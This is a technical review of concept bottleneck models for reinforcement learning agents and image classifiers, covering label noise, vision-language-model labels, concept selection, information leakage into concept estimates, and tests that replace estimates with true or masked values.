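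The evidence that labels go out of date is mixed. When Ye and colleagues limited LICORICE to a single round, its reward in *PixelCartPole* fell from 100% to 53%. In *DoorKey*, *DynamicObstacles* and *Boxing* the reward barely changed, although the concept error in *Boxing* rose from 0.05 to 0.14. How much on-policy labelling helps probably depends on how far the trained agent travels from where it started.

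### Labels from a vision-language model

GPT-4o labelled the two grid games well enough to be usable, but it labelled the rest poorly. In *PixelCartPole* it read the cart's position and the pole's angle almost exactly, but it had to compare frames to estimate their speeds, and those estimates were far off. In 38% of *DoorKey* frames it was wrong about whether the door was open, compared with 50% for random guessing. These figures are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would label the same frames.

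The estimator ended up about as inaccurate as the GPT-4o labels it was trained on. In *DoorKey*, the labels had an error of 0.30 and the estimator 0.31. In *DynamicObstacles* both figures were 0.13, and in *PixelCartPole* they were 0.24 and 0.25. Similar error rates don't prove that the estimator made the same mistakes as GPT-4o, but it clearly didn't average them out. Extra labels from GPT-4o didn't reliably help, and in *Boxing* the reward fell as the label budget grew.

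Researchers in image classification have used concept labels from other models for longer. A common method uses CLIP, a model that converts images and phrases into lists of numbers that can be compared. The label for the concept "grey back" is then the similarity between the photograph and that phrase. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested three designs that learn from CLIP or a similar model. On some tasks, the models' labels differed markedly from experts' labels, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. The classifiers could still predict the right answer from poor concepts, much as the *Pong* agent could win.

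*Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested whether a person can use such concepts to correct the model. Replacing wrong concept values with right ones improved predictions on photographs of birds and skin lesions for models trained on human labels, but not for models trained on CLIP's similarity scores.

### Random and systematic errors

Some label noise is harmless in principle. Suppose a source gets "the door is open" wrong with probability q, whatever the situation. When the door is open, a fraction 1 − q of the labels are right, so an estimator that answers "open" with probability p has an average log loss of

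−(1 − q) ln p − q ln(1 − p)

If a concept's true value is 1 but its label is wrong with probability q, the expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the estimator predicts p = 1 − q. With q = 0.2, the estimator learns to predict 0.8 instead of 1, which is underconfident but still above 0.5. With squared error, the best estimate is the average label, so label errors that average zero don't bias it.

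This argument depends on having many labels for each kind of situation. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a realistic number of labels by flipping some at random in a collection of bird photographs. With 40% of the concept labels flipped, concept accuracy fell from 96.5% to 85.4%, while accuracy at identifying species fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. The loss in concept accuracy was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, whose average accuracy dropped to 40%. For 189 of the 200 species, these included all five of the concepts that mattered most for recognising the bird.

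Rarity may be part of the reason. If 5% of birds have a yellow tail and the source flips 20% of the labels, then 23% of the photographs are labelled "yellow tail", and only about one in six of those labels is right. In a kitchen, the equivalent would be the soup being ready, which is rarely true but matters a great deal when it is. At 40% noise, giving the finished classifier the correct value of every concept raised its accuracy to only 53.1%, compared with 99.8% for a classifier trained on clean labels, because the noise had also impaired how the output part learned to use the concepts.

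Changing the loss can help somewhat with mislabeled concepts. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the log loss with one adapted from methods that train on comparisons between better and worse answers. The new loss generally performed better than log loss when concept labels were randomly flipped, though its performance also fell sharply when 40% were flipped.

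Real annotators seldom make mistakes at random. If a vision-language model labels every dark doorway as an open door, training the estimator on more of its labels will only reinforce the error.

*CDE* tests an agent trained on labels like these. Mao and colleagues assume that the object outlines from their vision-language model are unreliable, so the policy learns to reproduce them instead of receiving them as input. In one test, they randomly flipped pixels in the outlines. Even when the outlines were only 25% accurate, the robot arm succeeded at least 70% of the time on every task. At the same noise level, a comparison agent that received the outlines as input fell to 30% on one task.

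The vision-language model made a different kind of mistake. It outlined the object in the first frame of an episode and a tracker then followed that outline, so a mistake at the start could last for the whole episode. Mao and colleagues measured the overlap between the model's outlines and the true ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.91 for the object in the lifting task, 0.66 for the switch, 0.23 for the microwave handle, 0.17 for the cabinet and 0.007 for the knob.

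The arm that trained on these outlines still did better on the knob task than every comparison agent. That is a good result for exploration, which was the purpose of *CDE*, since reproducing the wrong outline may still focus the arm on the right part of the kitchen. But an internal value that reproduces outlines with an overlap of 0.007 does not represent the knob, so it is useless as a concept.

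### A label that fades during training

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent correct bad labels, which *CDE* tolerates. The agent plays Atari games using rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". A small network takes the horizontal and vertical distance between the two objects and outputs how true "left of" is, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The labels come from a language model, which writes a short Python function for each concept. At every update, the training program compares the network with this function at 49 × 49 evenly spaced distances and averages the log loss over them. The agent's policy has no influence on which distances the grid covers, so these labels can't go out of date in the way that LICORICE is designed to prevent. The weight of this alignment loss at step t of T is

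c_CA · (1 − γ_CA · t/T)

The constant c_CA sets the initial weight. If γ_CA is 0, the weight stays the same, and if γ_CA is 1, it falls steadily to zero by the end.

Shindo and colleagues want it to fall because a dictionary definition of "left" is wrong for some games. In *Kangaroo*, the player climbs ladders from platform to platform, and being to the left of a ladder is useful only when the player and the ladder are on the same platform. The scores below are averages over three training runs in a simplified version of the game that has no enemies.

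| Definitions of the concepts in *Kangaroo* | Score |
|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3,683 |
| Written by GPT-4o, used unchanged | 1,112 |
| Written by Claude, used unchanged | 910 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 |
| Learned from reward, with alignment to GPT-4o's definitions | 3,540 |
| Learned from reward, with alignment to Claude's definitions | 3,625 |

Neither the labels nor the reward was enough alone. In the game *Seaquest*, the alignment loss made little difference. The agent scored 874 and 981 with it and 953 without it. During training on *Kangaroo*, the agent reached more of its goals as its concepts moved further from the language model's definitions.

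Once the alignment loss is gone, three things help keep "left of" close to its definition. First, the input limits what the concept can become, because a network that receives only the distance between two objects can't represent much else. Second, the rules stay fixed while the concepts are learned, so "left of a ladder" has to be true in places where going right leads to reward. This discourages the agent from swapping left and right, but it ties the concept to reward and only indirectly to what the words mean. Third, the network started out close to the definition, and reward may never have pushed it far from there.

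These constraints are loose. In some runs, "left of a ladder" became true for ladders on other platforms, and "on a ladder" was biased towards the top platform wherever the ladder was. Shindo and colleagues suspect that the large reward for reaching the top caused the second error. Such errors typically appeared when c_CA was too small.

After 10 million steps they freeze the concept networks and train the rest of the agent for another 60 million steps in the full game. Freezing prevents further drift, but it also preserves any errors the concepts have already picked up, so the agent keeps whatever meaning of "left" the reward produced in those first 10 million steps. They call the alignment loss a warm start rather than a hard constraint, which seems right.

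### Which concepts to label

A designer also has to decide which concepts deserve labels, since omissions can cost reward and encourage leakage. Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), the algorithm that Raman and colleagues built on their idea of a decision-relevant concept, chooses from a longer list of candidates. It begins with an agent already trained without concepts and estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in situation s. The distance between two situations is the largest difference that any action makes:

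D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

Suppose adding a tomato is worth 12 when the pot holds two tomatoes and 2 when it holds three. The distance between these situations is at least 10, and a list of concepts without the tomato count would merge them. DRS looks for the k concepts that leave the smallest total distance between merged situations. It also requires the list to separate, if possible, three quarters of the pairs of situations in which the trained agent acts differently.

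The largest distance that remains between merged situations is the ε in the earlier bound on lost return, 2ε/(1 − γ)². Raman and colleagues proved that DRS finds the smallest possible ε for a list of k concepts. They also proved that if the estimates of Q are off by up to δ, the chosen list's ε exceeds the smallest one by at most 4δ. Both proofs also need a constraint on the order in which DRS separates pairs. Raman and colleagues dropped this constraint in their experiments because it made the results worse.

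They let DRS pick a quarter of the candidate concepts and compared it with three simpler methods, such as picking the concepts that vary most. With exact concept values, its reward was 159% higher than the best alternative's in *CartPole*, 44% higher in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% higher in a grid game with a key and a door, and 5% higher in *Boxing*. It did poorly in *Pong*. In the grid game, it consistently picked concepts for the direction the agent was facing, which two of the simpler methods left out.

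DRS also recovered a well-known, hand-picked list of 112 concepts for bird photographs from the original 312. The method that picks the concepts that vary most recovered the same list, so the bird photographs don't test decision-relevance.

Choosing the right concepts doesn't protect against wrong labels. Suppose the estimator gets every concept that distinguishes the two situations furthest apart in D wrong in just one of them. The policy can no longer tell them apart, and ε is as large as it can be. Raman and colleagues use this argument to prove that no selection method can guarantee a small ε when an adversary chooses the errors, however rare they are. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much reward could be lost. Estimators that were 95% accurate were enough for nearly full reward in their grid game, but not in *Pong* or the insulin simulation.

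### Concepts without labels

*Escaping Local Views* uses no concept labels, so it avoids the problem of wrong ones. In addition to the network that reconstructs the full state, each agent has a small decoder trained to reproduce the agent's own observation o from its concepts c. The loss is the squared error ‖D(c) − o‖², where D now stands for the decoder. This loss is meant to stop the concepts from drifting into arbitrary codes.

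The method names the concepts after training. For each concept, it measures how much the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as a particular enemy's state, changes when the concept changes. It then matches every part of the observation to a different concept to maximise the total influence. In one battle, this linked concept 9 to a particular enemy unit, and the concept became active just as the team began a counter-attack.

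The measured influences fall into distinct blocks, which suggests the network has kept different units apart to some extent. The matching is weaker evidence, because it would assign a concept to every part of the observation even if the information were spread evenly over all of them. Removing the decoder lowered the win rate most on the 6h_vs_8z map and made little difference on another, but win rates don't measure whether the concepts kept their meaning.

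Unlike a labelled concept, one anchored by reconstruction must carry information that is in the observation, so wrong labels can't corrupt it. However, the designer can't choose what the concept means, as with reconstruction of the full state.

### When the penalty enforces a mistake

The earlier calculation for the partner's column shows what a systematic error does to a jointly trained agent. Suppose the source of the labels always places the partner b cells too far to the right. The penalty becomes λ(ĉ − c − b)², and if the task gains g for each cell that the estimate moves to the right, training settles at

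ĉ = c + b + g/(2λ)

A larger λ shrinks the last term, as before, but does nothing about b. Let b be 1 and g be −0.3, so that the task favours an estimate further to the left:

| λ | Distance from the label, in cells | Distance from the truth, in cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Here the strongest penalty gives the least accurate estimate, because it stops reward from correcting the label, as it did for "left of a ladder" in *Kangaroo*. If a label is wrong, the penalty enforces a wrong concept, and a higher weight enforces it more strongly. Testing the agent on new situations won't expose the mistake if the same source labels them. At λ = 5, the estimate would appear to be off by only 0.03 of a cell. Ye and colleagues could tell that GPT-4o was wrong about the door in 38% of frames only because they could check its answers against the game's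 code.

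## How task information leaks into concept estimates

A concept estimate can carry task information even when the concept labels are correct. The label for "the door is open" is a yes or a no, but the agent's estimate is a number between 0 and 1, and the action head receives that number unrounded. Two estimates can agree equally well with the label and still differ in a way the action head can use. Most of what researchers know about this leakage comes from image classifiers.

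### One bit in a door estimate

Suppose a robot estimates the probability that a door is open. Its concept list has no entry for keys, but the robot should pick up a key if one is near and walk on otherwise. Suppose also that when the door is open, a key is near half the time, and the estimator gives 0.9 if a key is near and 0.6 if not. Both values round to "open", so the rounded estimate always matches the label in these cases. But the action head can respond differently to 0.9 and 0.6, and since the two are equally likely, the difference gives it exactly one bit of information about whether a key is near.

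This does increase the concept penalty. The log loss is 0.105 when the robot answers 0.9 and 0.511 when it answers 0.6. Compared with always answering 0.9, the loss is about 0.41 higher in half of the cases, or 0.20 higher on average. With λ at 0.1, that adds 0.02 to the combined loss. Training therefore favours the leak whenever the bit about the key lowers the task loss by more than 0.02.

The concept penalty depends on the size of the gap between estimates, not on how much information the gap carries. An estimator that output 0.9 and 0.89 would still pass on one bit, with an average extra log loss of less than 0.006. The action head would need large weights to react to such a small gap, and the agent might never learn the code if training is noisy. A higher λ penalises a wide gap more heavily, but it can't set a fixed penalty per bit.

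The penalty for leakage is even smaller when the observation leaves a concept uncertain. Suppose the pot is out of view and has an even chance of being full. The best estimate is 0.5. If the estimator instead outputs 0.55 when a key is near and 0.45 when it isn't, the log loss rises by only 0.005, because the loss is flat at its minimum. A robot that sees a five-by-five window often faces this kind of uncertainty.

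### Task leakage and leakage between concepts

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the right answer and H is uncertainty, measured in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the true concepts are known. The second is what remains when the estimates are known as well. Leakage is the difference, so it measures how much the estimates add to the truth. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses the same definition.

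A classifier's training data include the label y. An agent has no such labels, but the best action can take their place. When the door is open, the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether to pick up a key or walk on. The estimate removes all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit. If keys made no difference to the best action, the estimate would still carry a bit about them, but the formula would give zero because it counts only information relevant to the task.

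The formula also misses information that one concept's estimate carries about another concept on the list. Suppose the designer adds "a key is near" as a concept. The true concepts now determine the best action, so the estimates add nothing to them and the formula gives zero leakage. Yet the door estimate still varies with the key. If a person corrects a wrong key estimate, the door estimate still contains the error, and the action head may rely on it.

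*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. Task leakage occurs when an estimate ĉᵢ contains more information about the answer y than the true concept cᵢ does, so that I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y). Leakage between concepts occurs when two estimates contain more information about each other than the true concepts do, so that I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ). Both definitions compare estimates with true concepts because the true concepts are often related. For example, a pot that is cooking is also full, so the estimates of "cooking" and "full" should share some information.

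### Early evidence from classifiers

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues tested jointly trained models that predicted a patient's arthritis grade from knee x-rays, each with only one of ten concepts in its bottleneck. For comparison, they trained a predictor on each concept's true value. A model that passes on only its concept should do no better than the matching predictor. The predictors' typical errors ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept, while the jointly trained models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. With all ten concepts, joint training reached an error of 0.42, only slightly lower than with one.

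Some of the surplus may be harmless detail. The x-ray concepts are coarse grades, and a continuous estimate can show that a bone spur is large for its grade. The formula also counts such detail as leakage. But this detail is unlikely to be the main explanation for the surplus, because the best one-concept joint model used one of the two concepts whose true values were least informative.

Sequential training, in which the estimator never receives a task gradient, gave errors between 0.56 and 0.76. Margeloiu and colleagues considered these similar to the errors of the predictor given true concept values, and concluded that the estimators had no incentive to learn the answer. For nine of the ten concepts, however, the sequential model's error was slightly lower than the predictor's, which suggests that its estimates carried a little extra task information.

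Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept estimates can carry a lot of information about the task. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to estimate two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every remaining image. They then fixed this network and trained a second one to judge from the two estimates whether a digit was odd or even. Because the true concepts never varied, the second network should have been right half the time if the estimates carried only concept information, but it was right 69% of the time.

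The first network passed on information about whether a digit was odd, although nothing in its training favoured this, because each probability reflects how far an image lies from the concept's boundary. A 9, for example, looks more like a 4 than a 0 does. The estimates for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

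Even estimates of meaningless concepts leak task information. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of images with random planes and used which side of a plane an image fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, a network could tell odd numbers from even ones with 92% accuracy using the estimated probabilities and 78% using only zeros and ones. The amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In an artificial task where the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy, the estimates gave 95.9% with one output function and 89.5% with another.

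The same could happen in an agent such as LICORICE, whose action head can learn to use whatever the frozen estimates happen to contain.

### Measuring leakage

Based on the formula, one can test for leakage directly by training one predictor of y on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the estimates, then comparing their log losses. The result depends on the predictors. If the second one is too simple to decode the extra information, the test will miss the leak.

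Parisini and colleagues instead score each concept separately. Their score for task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y) )

and they build a similar score for each pair of concepts. The difference in the brackets can never exceed I(y; ĉᵢ | cᵢ), the leakage in that one estimate. A clearly positive score is therefore good evidence of a leak, but a score of zero can hide one if the estimate is also inaccurate, because what it has lost about the concept cancels out what it has gained about the task.

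Parisini and colleagues trained classifiers on three artificial datasets and on photographs of birds and skin lesions. The table shows three pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy. Some models pass on each concept as a probability p and others as a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can be any number. For the last column, they gave each model the true concepts and compared its accuracy with that of an output part trained on true concepts from the start.

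| Dataset | Concept format and λ | Concept accuracy (%) | Task accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost with true concepts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | Probability, 5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 0 |
| | Logit, 5 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 30 |
| Flat shapes | Logit, 5 | 99.3 | 96.5 | 0 |
| | Logit, 0.5 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 14 |
| Solid shapes | Probability, 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| | Probability, 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 67 |

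In the last pair, both models get every concept and every answer right, but one loses two thirds of its accuracy when it receives the true concept values instead of its own estimates, because its output part had come to depend on other information in those estimates. The leakage scores distinguished the two models in all three pairs. Across the datasets, the task leakage score had a correlation of between 0.49 and 0.84 with the accuracy lost, so it is a useful warning of the loss but can't predict its size precisely.

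Increasing λ reduced leakage, but the scores levelled off above zero. Beyond a λ of about 10, some models failed to learn the task and others began to leak more again. Logits leaked more than probabilities even at high λ, presumably because they can carry more extra information. Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using an output part too simple for the task increased leakage in 7 of 9, because some of the calculation then had to happen in the estimates.

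Representing each concept by a vector leaves much more room for task information to leak in. Concept embedding models, like Balloch's world model, compute this vector as a weighted average of one vector for "present" and one for "absent". The concept penalty applies to the probability that sets the weights, but the output part uses the resulting vector. Parisini and colleagues found that these vectors carried a great deal of information about the task whatever the settings. Raising λ made each vector more informative about its own concept, but also about all the others. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise notes that such models tend to amplify leakage.

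Balloch's reported concept accuracy also measures the probabilities, so it doesn't show what other information the vectors passed to the policy. His overlap penalty doesn't show this either, because it only compares each concept's vector with the residual vector.

### Rounding, blocked gradients and decision trees

The obvious remedy is to round each estimate to 0 or 1 before the output part receives it. In the door example, 0.9 and 0.6 both become 1, so the bit is lost. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues tested rounding on small artificial classification problems in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). In one problem, the concept has no bearing on the answer, so accuracy should be about 50%. It was 86% with unrounded estimates and 50% with rounded ones.

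Rounding also discards real uncertainty. In another of their problems, the concept is impossible to determine whenever the answer is "no", so an uncertain estimate is a clue to the answer. Rounding cut accuracy there from almost 100% to 52%. To recover the clue, Lockhart and colleagues ran the estimator many times with different units switched off at random, rounded each result and averaged them. This gave 95% on the second problem and stayed at 50% on the first. Strictly, the 95% also depends on leakage, because the estimator's uncertainty carries information that the true concept does not. Whether to allow it depends on what people take the estimate to mean. Someone who reads 0.5 as "can't tell" will not be misled if the agent treats it the same way.

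Rounding may not stop a jointly trained agent from leaking task information through its concept estimates. When the pot is out of view, for example, the agent might estimate the probability that it is full as 0.55 if a key is near and 0.45 if it isn't. These round to "full" and "not full", so the rounded estimate still shows whether a key is near. Concept accuracy doesn't fall, because any answer would be right half the time. If the agent's position shows that the pot is out of view, the action head can learn to use the pot estimate as a key detector in just those places. This requires a training method that can pass a gradient through the rounding step. Measuring I(y; ĉ | c) would reveal the leak, but checking concept accuracy would not.

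Blocking the task gradient removes the incentive to build such codes, but it doesn't remove the accidental leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found, and it can greatly reduce task accuracy. Ragkousis and Parbhoo trained classifiers to recognise handwritten digits from concepts such as the thickness, length and slant of the strokes, each graded small, medium or large. These concepts are a poor guide to the digit. Accuracy was 52% with sequential training and 98% with joint training at a λ of 0.1, although the concept estimates were less accurate with joint training. At a λ of 100, accuracy fell back to 56%, so nearly all of the advantage of joint training in this case came from leakage.

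Grupen's robots earned comparable rewards in the basic kitchen with the gradient blocked, which suggests that his list of concepts covered most of what the task there required. With a worse list, blocking the gradient would probably reduce rewards more.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo's method allows some leakage but shows where it occurs. It works on classifiers that make their final prediction with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the concepts.

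1. They train a tree on the true concepts. Each of its end points collects examples that the concepts can't usefully separate any further.
2. At each end point, they replace the concepts already used on the way there with the estimator's probabilities and let the tree ask more questions.
3. Any further separation must come from the probabilities. They measure it as the drop in uncertainty about the answer, in bits.

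Two species of woodpecker reached the same end point in the decision tree when it used the true concepts. The tree then separated them by whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was above 70%. A person can at least read this rule and judge it. The rule may be sensible, because the bird labels are the same for every photograph of a species and don't reflect how clearly a pattern shows in each one.

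In a small test with the digits 6, 8 and 9, the extra questions at one end point added 0.23 bits of information with sequential training and 0.97 bits with joint training. The tree can use leaked information only at its end points, which limits its accuracy. With an incomplete list of bird concepts, it identified 47.4% of the species, compared with 46.5% for a tree with rounded concepts and 55.6% for one that could use probabilities throughout. Large trees are also hard to read. A policy would need a tree that chose good actions, which Ragkousis and Parbhoo didn't try to build.

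### Residual channels and whitening

Another remedy is a residual channel like the one in Balloch's world model. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds one to the policies of agents in a game of tag between two robot teams. In the two-against-two game, the action head receives 9 labelled units and 23 residual units. Versions without a residual channel are called "hard", although their estimates aren't rounded.

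A residual channel could simply duplicate the concepts, and the action head could then ignore the labelled units. To discourage this, the method whitens the bottleneck. It collects the values of all the units over a batch of situations in a table X and computes

X′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (X − μ)

where μ holds each unit's mean, and D and Λ hold the directions in which the units vary together and the amount of variation along each. The operation subtracts the means, rescales every direction to the same spread and rotates the result back. Afterwards, no unit has any correlation with another.

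In practice, the decorrelation was often partial. The method approaches X′ in steps, but more steps made training less stable, so the robots were often trained with only a few. The paper also suggests that a larger residual channel makes the policy rely less on its concepts, but leaves a full analysis of interpretability to later work.

Complete whitening would still not make the residual channel independent of the concepts, because correlation only measures how well a straight line fits. Suppose a partner is one cell to the left, straight ahead or one cell to the right, with equal probability, and the concept x is −1, 0 or 1 accordingly. Let a residual unit hold r = x². The covariance of the two is

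E[x·x²] − E[x]·E[x²] = E[x³] − 0 = 0

so whitening leaves them as they are, apart from their scale. But r is 0 exactly when the partner is straight ahead. It carries 0.92 bits about the partner's position, out of a possible 1.58, and this may well be the part that matters for avoiding a collision. If somebody changes the concept from "ahead" to "left", the residual unit will still indicate that the partner is in the way.

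Mahinpei and colleagues found such dependence in a whitened digit classifier. Its concept units passed the usual tests of purity, yet a small network could recover any of three concepts from any single unit with over 95% accuracy. Each unit was a grid of numbers, and the tests used only a single summary of it, which leaves more room for hidden information than a robot's single number does. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) proposes penalising an estimate of the mutual information between concepts and residual, which also covers curved relationships. That estimate comes from another trained model, so its accuracy depends on that model.

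Whitening also doesn't remove task information from the labelled units, and adding a residual channel may not remove it either. Mahinpei and colleagues tested the effect of adding a spare unit on an artificial task with three independent concepts, one of which had no label. They measured how well each unit ranked cases with the unlabelled concept above cases without it, using the AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The two labelled units scored about 0.75 without a spare unit, and still scored 0.68 and 0.69 with one. The spare unit didn't reliably pick up the unlabelled concept.

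### A defence of leakage

These remedies tend to reduce accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, or let some leakage through. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete lists are normal and that useful classifiers therefore need leakage. Its main example uses bird photographs with 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model whose parts were trained independently, which leaked very little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 unlabelled units beside the 22 concepts identified 73.3%, and its concept estimates were nearly as good, with an AUROC of 0.937 compared with 0.939 for the first model.

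Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models hardly respond when a person corrects their concepts. The proposed solution is an extra loss. During training, the program replaces all the concept estimates with the true values c, keeps the residual information r, and penalises the task error that results. If the output part is flexible enough, the lowest value this loss can reach is

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)

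Since H(y | c) is fixed, lowering the loss means increasing the information about y that r adds to the concepts. On this account, leakage is benign if r supplies information missing from the concept list and the information about each concept stays in the part that a person can overwrite.

The extra loss directly ensures only the first of these conditions. For the other, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the hypothesis that networks favour simple solutions, and that it is simpler to use a concept where it already is than to copy it elsewhere. In one experiment that supports this, a network trained with the extra loss but no concept penalty still learned to represent the concepts in the units that the program had overwritten, with an average AUROC of 0.81.

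Part of the dispute is over what "leakage" means. Espinosa Zarlenga counts anything in a residual channel as leakage. If the term instead means extra information in a concept estimate, the 73.3% model is mainly evidence for residual channels. It shows that a large residual channel can coexist with accurate concepts that respond to correction, but not that a door estimate can safely double as a key detector.

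The evidence that the model uses its concepts normally is also weaker than it looks. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in the leaky model and in a model with little leakage. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two models with little leakage share. But this comparison leaves out the smaller weights, and 500 of those can add up to a large effect. The leaky model's extra 26 points of accuracy had to come from information outside the 22 concepts, so for many birds the listed concepts leave out something that decided the answer.

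Espinosa Zarlenga also cites concept embedding models as leaky models that respond well to correction, but Parisini and colleagues point out that training these models often involves inserting a concept's correct value, which selects the matching vector. This can teach the network to put more information about the answer into the vector for the correct value than into the other one. A correction then improves the answer partly by selecting the vector with more information. Parisini and colleagues found this pattern in two of five datasets. Where it occurs, a good response to correction is a sign of leakage, so it can't show that the leakage is harmless.

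Parisini and colleagues offer the better evidence that leakage can make a model with perfect scores unreliable, but removing all leakage can also make a classifier too inaccurate to use, a point for which Espinosa Zarlenga makes the better case. They agree that missing concepts cause leakage. Parisini and colleagues conclude that this kind of model may not suit a task without a sufficient concept list, while Espinosa Zarlenga would accept an explanation that covers only part of each decision.

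Neither tested agents, and direct evidence about agents is still limited. One example is the slight drop in reward in Grupen's *Clean Up* test. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the concern that leaked information may consist of shortcuts that fail when conditions change. This risk is especially high for agents because their own actions change the situations they meet. A kitchen robot with a residual channel could estimate the pot and its partner perfectly and still choose its path using a cue outside its listed concepts, such as a habit of this particular partner.

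## Testing a policy by replacing its concept estimates

Measuring leakage directly requires knowing the right answer for each situation, which nobody knows for most agents. A concept intervention requires only changing an estimate and recording what the agent does next.

### What a replacement should do

Suppose the kitchen robot uses its estimate of the number of tomatoes in the pot only as a tomato count. Replacing the estimate with the true number should then help if the estimate was wrong and change nothing if it was right. A false number should change the robot's behaviour predictably. For example, a false "three" should make it fetch a dish. If the robot gets less reward with true values, or reacts to false ones in ways unrelated to tomatoes, the policy may be using the number for something else.

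Grupen measures the effect on reward as

E[ Σ r(sₜ, π(ĉₜ)) ] − E[ Σ r(sₜ, π(c̄ₜ)) ]

where π is the action head and c̄ is the replacement value. The two runs drift apart as soon as one action differs, so the result includes everything that follows from that action. This can be misleading. In one *Clean Up* team, interventions raised or lowered the rewards of agents 1 and 2 together, as if the two were cooperating. In fact agent 1 was following agent 4, which cleaned the river and left newly grown fruit behind. Agent 1 timed its runs by two estimates, the nearest pollution and the direction agent 4 was facing. When Grupen overwrote either of them, agent 1 ran into agent 2, and both lost reward.

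### True values in *Clean Up*

The most direct test replaces every estimate with the true value at every time step. Grupen did this to trained policies in *Clean Up*, over 100 test runs with five random seeds, and the average reward fell slightly. He concludes that there may be some leakage but that the agents mostly learned to estimate the concepts faithfully.

Leakage would explain the drop, because replacing an estimate with the true value removes any other information the estimate carried. But it may also occur because the action head was trained on estimates rather than exact values. Suppose another agent is out of view and equally likely to be in column 2 or column 8. An estimate of 5 minimises the expected squared error, so the action head learns that 5 often means the agent is out of view. If the program now supplies the true value of 2, the action head receives a value that mostly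 occurred in training when the other agent was in plain view, and it may choose an action suited to that case. It may also have learned to compensate for a regular error in the estimates, in which case it will overcorrect when the error disappears.

A small drop doesn't show that leakage is small either. The change in reward is roughly

gain from corrected errors − loss of extra information − cost of unfamiliar values

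In a hypothetical case, correcting the errors might raise the reward by 8 points, while losing the extra information lowers it by 9 and the unfamiliar values lower it by 1. The reward would fall by only 2 points, even though the policy relied heavily on leaked information. Averaging can also hide a leak that matters in only a few situations.

For the same reason, an improvement doesn't rule out leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its image classifiers became steadily more accurate as the experimenters corrected more groups of concepts, and takes this as a sign of minimal leakage. The steady rise shows that the classifiers use correct concept values, but it would also appear if leakage were considerable and correcting the errors had a larger effect on accuracy.

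*Measuring What Matters* describes a control that helps separate these effects by overwriting the concepts with the model's own answers, in the same format as a correction, so that no answer changes. In a standard bottleneck model that classified pictures of robots, this did not change accuracy, while the correct labels raised it by 25.4%. In models with machine-written concepts, the model's own answers lowered accuracy about as much as the correct labels did, so the harm came from the overwriting, not the labels.

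The same control could be applied to an agent, for example by rounding its position estimates to whole cells. If reward fell as much as it does with true values, correcting the estimates would not be the cause of the drop. But rounding also deletes any information hidden in the decimals, so the control can't show whether reward fell because leaked information was lost or because the values were unfamiliar. Training a new action head on the true values would remove the unfamiliarity. If the new head still earned less reward than the original policy, the old estimates must have carried useful information that the concept list lacks.

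Grupen got comparable reward with the task gradient blocked, which he also takes as reassurance that joint training doesn't succeed by "hacking" the estimates. But he ran that comparison in the basic kitchen, where each cook can work alone and extra information about the partner helps little. Even a policy that could manage without leaked information may use it if training on task reward can add it to the estimates.

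### Masking what an agent knows about its teammate

Grupen used false values mainly to test whether agents coordinate. He trained ten policies in the basic kitchen with λ at 0.1, then replaced every estimate each agent made about its teammate with a fixed value. He again used 100 test runs with five seeds.

In one team, one robot carried tomatoes to the pot while the other carried dishes and delivered the soup. Masking the teammate ruined this team's reward. In another team, each robot cooked on its own side of the kitchen, and masking did no harm. Without masking, the two teams would be hard to tell apart by reward. Across all the policies, the damage also depended on the layout. In the impassable kitchen, where the cooks must hand things over the counter, reward fell almost to zero. In two layouts where handing things over is useful but optional, it fell a lot but not as close to zero,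 and in the basic kitchen it fell least.

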